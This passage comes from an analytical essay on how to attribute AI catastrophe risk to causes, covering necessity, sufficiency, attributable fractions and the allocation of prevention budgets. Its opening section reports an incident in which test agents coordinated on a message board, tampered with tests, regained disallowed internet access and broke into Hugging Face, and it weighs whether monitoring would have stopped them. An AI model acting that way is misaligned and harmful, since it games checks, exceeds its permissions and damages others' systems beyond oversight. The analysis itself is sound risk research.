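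There is also a fairly strong case that communication was necessary. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the milestones it lists concern tampering with the tests and building shared tools, not the break-in itself, and METR says that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult some of them were. Without communication, the agents might still have broken in, but more slowly, or one of them might have done it alone.

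The most specific counterfactual claim is OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on these tests. The statement supports the claim that staff would have known sooner if monitoring had been running. Whether the intrusion would still have happened depends on how they would have responded.

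Monitoring alone might not have prevented the breach. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. The security team responded to a related problem on 5 July and tests resumed, but by 8 July agents had regained internet access and rebuilt the board. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Monitoring with that rule would have been much more likely to prevent the breach than monitoring alone. OpenAI also used hindsight to improve its monitors during the investigation, so the system it had in July might not have done as well.

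The largest effect OpenAI reported comes from an evaluation it created afterwards, in which the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applies to each agent, the probability that the missing safeguards were necessary for a given agent's misbehaviour is at least 99%. But the tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of starting an intrusion. At least one almost certainly will. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.01%, there is still a 63% chance that at least one starts an intrusion, so the probability that the missing safeguards were necessary for the intrusion is only 37%. If an intrusion instead needed hundreds of agents to take part, the same cut would almost certainly have prevented it. The reports don't establish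 which case is closer to what happened.

METR thinks OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which were deliberately off, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. It did not assess whether they would have stopped the attack, because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warn that these agents made mistakes.

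Tian and Pearl say that their probabilities are too crude for events with several stages, where the route from cause to effect matters. The intrusion was that kind of event. Blocking one step would have prevented it only if the agents had no other way forward, and these agents were unusually persistent in looking for alternatives.

The reports contain less evidence about sufficiency. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. But most agents on the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so this figure is only weak evidence that meeting the group was nearly enough to make an agent join. An agent that had solved its task and never seen the board belongs, like Mr B, to a group that nobody studied. Some agents saw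 the board and refused to take part.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and Bonta called it the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Both statements are closer to claims about sufficiency, because they imply that OpenAI's choices made such an attack likely. Proof that better monitoring would have prevented the attack would not establish this.

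To estimate how likely the intrusion was, we would need to know how many similar tests with equally weak safeguards ended without one. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta saying the attack was one of 80 known incidents, but 80 in a hundred tests would imply a much higher risk than 80 in a million. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If labs with more cautious cultures have had similar intrusions, OpenAI's culture may not have been necessary for this one, but it could still have been enough to make one likely.

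## Choosing a measure for decisions about prevention

A court judging the Hugging Face attack has to ask whether it would have happened anyway. A government with money to spend on preventing the next disaster has to ask how much each option would lower the risk. The right measure depends on the question, and for racing in the running example the measures give very different figures:

| Question | Measure | Figure for racing |
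|---|---|---|
| What share of catastrophes do we file under racing? | Label share | 0% |
| How much risk would disappear if racing ended? | Attributable fraction | 50% |
| How much would disappear if racing ended after somebody had solved alignment? | Sequential share | 20% |
| What is racing's portion if the portions must add up to the total? | Shapley share | 25% |
| Companies were racing and a catastrophe happened. Would it have happened without the race? | Probability of necessity | 56% |
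| Nobody is racing and all is well. Would a race lead to catastrophe? | Probability of sufficiency | 5% |
| How much risk would disappear if racing fell by a fifth? | Potential impact fraction | 10% |

Label shares are good for describing what could happen. Someone deciding how much vaccine to stockpile needs to know that 30 of the 100 catastrophes involve a pathogen, but not whether a race contributed. Shapley shares are for cases where the portions have to add up to the total, such as dividing the cost of a compensation fund. For prevention, we need to know the effect of a change, and real changes usually reduce a cause without eliminating it.

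### Partial reductions

The attributable fraction assumes that a cause disappears completely. As the *BMJ* article *Population attributable fraction* points out, this is often unrealistic, because many people will go on smoking whatever the law says and however many programmes help them to quit. Epidemiologists therefore also use the potential impact fraction, the share of total risk that would disappear if a cause changed by a stated amount:

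potential impact fraction = (risk now − risk after the change) / risk now

*Epidemiology 101*, a guide to software for calculating potential impact fractions, gives the example of a ban on smoking in some public places that halves people's exposure to second-hand smoke. The attributable fraction is the special case in which exposure falls to the level with the lowest possible risk. That level isn't always zero, since nobody can have a blood pressure of zero, for example. Barendregt and Veerman note in *Categorical versus continuous risk factors and the calculation of potential impact fractions* that researchers increasingly use potential impact fractions in such cases. Racing between AI companies may be similar, since some competition will remain under almost any policy.

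The measure also works for things that protect people. Mitsakakis, Wijeysundera and Krahn use it to estimate how many deaths doctors could prevent by giving an existing treatment to more patients. An analyst could similarly estimate how the risk of catastrophe would change if twice as many developers used a particular safeguard.

When we know the relative risks, we can compare the population's average relative risk before and after the change. In the example we used to test Levin's formula, AI systems were misaligned in half of the futures and misalignment multiplied the risk by 4. The average was 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. If misalignment fell by a fifth, to 40% of futures, the average would be 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The potential impact fraction is (2.5 − 2.2) / 2.5 = 12%, a fifth of the attributable fraction of 60%.

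It is exactly a fifth only because we assumed the programme reaches a random fifth of the misaligned futures. If the developers who adopt a new alignment method are the careful ones, whose systems would rarely have caused a catastrophe, a 20% fall in misalignment might prevent far less than 12% of the risk.

### Small cuts and large cuts

Suppose we can cut any of the four causes in the running example by 20%. This means that each cause disappears completely from a random fifth of the futures that contain it, independently of the other causes. Cutting one cause and leaving the others alone averts 12 catastrophes for misalignment (M), 6 for misuse (U), 2 for accidents (A) and 10 for racing (R). The sum is 30, but if we make all four cuts together, we avert 28:

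| Catastrophes | Chance of averting each | Averted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 that need one listed cause | 20% | 6 |
| 60 that need two listed causes | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 21.6 |
| 10 with redundant causes | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **28** |

The double-counting is small because two 20% cuts seldom reach the same future. It grows quickly with larger cuts:

| Cut to every cause | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of all four together |
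|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 30 | 28 |
| 50% | 75 | 62.5 |
| 100% | 150 | 100 |

If we write the cut as a fraction x, the gap between the columns is 50x², so doubling the cuts quadruples the gap. An analyst can therefore add the effects of a few modest programmes with little error, but not the effects of eliminating several causes.

Small programmes can still overlap a lot if they aren't independent. Suppose the same cautious companies adopt the alignment method, apply the misuse safeguards, check for accidents and stop racing. If all four cuts fall in the same fifth of futures, they avert only the 20 catastrophes in that fifth. The sum of 30 counts 12 of these twice, because they needed two causes, and leaves out the 2 with redundant causes. If no two cuts fall in the same future, they avert the full 30.

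Ranking causes by Shapley share can mislead for partial reductions, as it can for complete removal. Misuse and racing both have a share of 25, but a 20% cut in misuse averts 6 catastrophes and a 20% cut in racing averts 10.

### Ord's proportionality principle

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a rule for dividing the world's spending among existential risks. If the risks are equally tractable, or we have no idea which are more tractable, the ideal portfolio "allocates resources to each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk". A risk is more tractable if the same effort removes a larger fraction of it. Critics point out that Ord credits the rule to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had conjectured it without proof.

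The rule that spending on each risk should be proportional to its contribution follows from one assumption about how returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* argues that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling of the budget does about the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar spent on a risk is then proportional to the risk's contribution divided by the money already spent on it. If an extra dollar did more good on one risk than on another, we could do better by moving money to the first. The best split therefore makes these values equal, which happens when spending is proportional to contribution.

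Other assumptions lead to other splits. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, a blog post, uses a model in which the benefit grows with the square root of the effort. The best split is then proportional to the square of each contribution. If returns don't diminish at all, everything should go to the largest contributor. For $100 million, small cuts, equal tractability and the attributable fractions from the running example, the best splits in millions would be:

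| How the benefit grows | M | U | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of spending | 40 | 20 | 7 | 33 |
| With the square root of spending | 51 | 13 | 1 | 35 |
| In proportion to spending | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Contribution" here has to mean the attributable fraction, since that determines how much risk a small reduction in a cause prevents. The fractions add up to 150%, so we scale them down to fit the budget. If we used Shapley shares under the logarithmic assumption, racing would get $25 million instead of $33 million, even though its effects would be the same.

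Ord's critics mainly object that he analyzes the size of the risks in depth but hardly analyzes their tractability. They suggest that scientists understand biological risks fairly well and that the remaining work is mostly engineering and regulation, whereas there is no agreed account of how unaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. If so, the same effort might achieve much less against AI risk. In the running example, if $10 million would remove 20% of misuse but only 5% of racing, spending it on misuse would avert 6 catastrophes and spending it on racing would avert 2.5, which reverses the ranking.

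The principle applies only when the risks are equally tractable or we can't tell which is more tractable, so the objection doesn't refute it. Ord also writes that probabilities alone aren't enough to decide which risks should get the most attention. But funders often have some evidence about tractability, and they should use it when they do. A footnote in the book gives a rough guide, which is that changing the odds of any risk by a given factor may take about the same effort. Cutting the odds by 10% lowers a 50% risk by 2.6 percentage points, but a 1% or 99% risk by only about 0.1.

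The principle also describes the world's total spending, so a single funder has to consider what others already spend. The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the usual formula, in which the impact of the next dollar is importance times tractability times neglectedness. Under the logarithmic assumption, if the world spends $100 million on alignment and $10 million on ending the race, the next dollar prevents about eight times as much risk if spent on ending the race as on alignment, even though misalignment has the larger fraction.

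### An experiment on dividing a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people divide money among several independent risks. Each participant had a hypothetical $100 million to spend on preventing three disasters, any of which would be an existential catastrophe. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how far that probability would fall if the whole budget went to it. Participants had to minimise the chance that at least one disaster happened. Each solved 6 of 120 such problems, and the analysis covers 2,072 people in the United States who passed an attention check.

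To survive, humanity has to avoid every disaster, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives 9% × 40% = 3.6% overall, while raising the 40% to 80% gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The 5-point improvement is better because it more than doubles the chance it applies to, while the 40-point improvement exactly doubles it.

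Elga and colleagues prove that the best division of a budget depends on the current chance of surviving each risk, divided by the amount the whole budget would raise that chance. Money should go first to the risks where this ratio is lowest. Suppose we have a 30% chance of surviving one disaster and a 50% chance of surviving another, and spending all of a $100 million budget on either would raise its chance by 40 percentage points. The best plan spends $75 million on the first and $25 million on the second. This raises both chances to 60%, for a 36% chance of surviving both, compared with 35% under an even split.

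The participants rightly gave more money to risks that were cheaper to reduce, but they gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model of their choices, matching the best allocations would have required almost four times as much weight on survival chances, but only about a quarter more weight on cost.

People also spread the money more evenly than they should have. On a scale from 0 (one disaster gets everything) to about 1.10 (an even split), the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. The comparison may exaggerate this gap because it seems to use the average allocation for each problem. If half the participants had put everything into one disaster and half into another, the average would have been an even split between the two, which nobody chose.

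Changing the instructions didn't bring participants' allocations any closer to the best ones. One group saw the problem described in terms of survival instead of disaster, and another also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival. Of the people shown the factors, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in the other groups. The participants were members of the public, so policymakers might do better. The experiment also assumed that returns don't diminish, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic in most situations.

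When Elga posted the results on a forum, a commenter objected that the risks were far too high. In the posted example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of surviving all three was below 0.1%. If every risk is 10% or less, adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer, and the money should go wherever it reduces risk by the most percentage points. Elga agreed that the difference is modest in that case. A separate study, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, used risks of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, but its participants decided how much to spend on a single risk in each of 100 rounds, so it doesn't test how people divide a budget among several risks.

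The commenter's point holds for independent risks, but causes that need each other overlap just as much when the total risk is low. If the running example had a total risk of 0.1% instead of 10%, with the same mix of futures, the attributable fractions would still add up to 150%.

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, so that nobody has to combine the separate effects in their head. This is good advice for interacting causes too. Here are two plans in the running example, with the number of catastrophes each averts:

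| Cut to both causes | Misalignment and racing | Misalignment and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8 | 18 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 45 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 |

The plan that includes racing is better until the cuts reach two-thirds, and after that the plan that includes misuse is better. Ranking the causes by attributable fraction would put racing ahead of misuse at every scale.

### Programmes that work only together

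The calculations above still assume that a fifth of a programme does about a fifth of the good. Côté and Steuwer argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (2022) that this is false for many important programmes. They criticise charity evaluators for "myopic marginalism", the practice of assuming that the next donation to a charity will do about as much good as past ones did.

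In their example, a farmer called Mnemosyne wants to clear a heavy rock from her field. She can't lift it alone, but she can with her wife, Scathach. Each worker's benefit depends on whether the other is there, so the first adds nothing and the second adds a cleared field, although both were equally necessary. If Mnemosyne judged future workers by what the first one achieved, she would never hire anybody, and her field would not be cleared.

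Social customs can work the same way. A family in China that stopped binding its daughters' feet would have harmed their chances of marriage as long as everyone else continued. Côté and Steuwer report that the practice had lasted a thousand years but ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. A campaign that measured the benefit of persuading each family separately would have seen almost none until that minority was nearly large enough.

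Racing has some of this structure, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without reducing the risk. Suppose the earlier treaty, which prevents 40 catastrophes, works only if all four leading companies sign. The first three signatures then prevent nothing and the fourth prevents all 40, so crediting each with 10 would be wrong in every case. A 20% cut in racing averted 10 catastrophes because we modeled it as ending the race completely in a fifth of the futures. Making every race a fifth less intense might avert none.

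Côté and Steuwer say Shapley values could in principle solve the problem, but that calculating them requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would achieve. We usually don't even know how many people have to change before a custom collapses. But Mnemosyne, like the two donors in Sempere's example, can compare the totals without dividing the credit.

A more serious difficulty is that we don't know how many signatures the treaty needs. If ten companies are racing and we consider every number from one to ten equally likely, each signature averts an average of 4 catastrophes. But the equal probabilities are a guess, and Côté and Steuwer consider this kind of knowledge too limited to support an estimate.

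A funder might respond by supporting only programmes with well-measured effects, such as better filters for dangerous requests. Côté and Steuwer accept that dislike of uncertainty is a legitimate reason to do this, but deny that anyone has to share it. They add that if a method nearly always misses the benefits of one kind of programme, a low score reflects the method rather than the programme. So if three signatures on a treaty have had no visible effect, that is poor evidence that the fourth would have none, though this doesn't show that the treaty would work.

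### A checklist for published attributions

Someone who reads that a certain percentage of AI risk comes from a certain cause can ask:

1. **What is the total?** The source should define the catastrophe, give a date and state the total risk, so that readers can convert a share of the risk into percentage points.
2. **Which question does the percentage answer?** It could be a label share, the effect of removing a cause or a portion of a total. If the percentages add up to exactly 100%, they probably aren't separate removal effects.
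3. **What happened to the mixed cases?** A label share needs a rule for catastrophes with several causes, and a Shapley share needs a list of causes, which somebody chose.
4. **What change would remove the cause?** Levine asks which available intervention would produce the reduction that an attributable fraction assumes. The source should also say who acts, when, and how others respond.
5. **How large is the change?** An estimate for complete removal is a poor forecast for a modest programme, especially one that works only above some threshold.
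6. **What else has already changed?** Ending the race, for example, prevents much less once alignment is solved.
7. **Is there a figure for the causes together?** Without one, readers can't tell how much the separate effects overlap.
8. **Where did the probabilities come from?** A forecast of the risk *given* that something happens isn't an estimate of what would happen if somebody made it happen. Readers also need to see how much the experts disagreed.
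9. **Does the wording fit the measure?** Columbia Public Health warns authors not to confuse excess cases with etiologic ones. "Misalignment caused 60% of catastrophes" is a different claim from "60% would not have happened without misalignment".
10. **Does a recommendation to spend money consider costs?** A large cause may be expensive to reduce, or other funders may already be paying for most of the useful work.

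"Misalignment is 60% of AI risk" fails most of these tests. A better version, using the running example's invented numbers, would be: "We put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. If every developer used a method that removed misalignment, and nothing else changed, the risk would be 4%. If companies had already stopped racing, the same method would reduce the risk from 5% to 2%."
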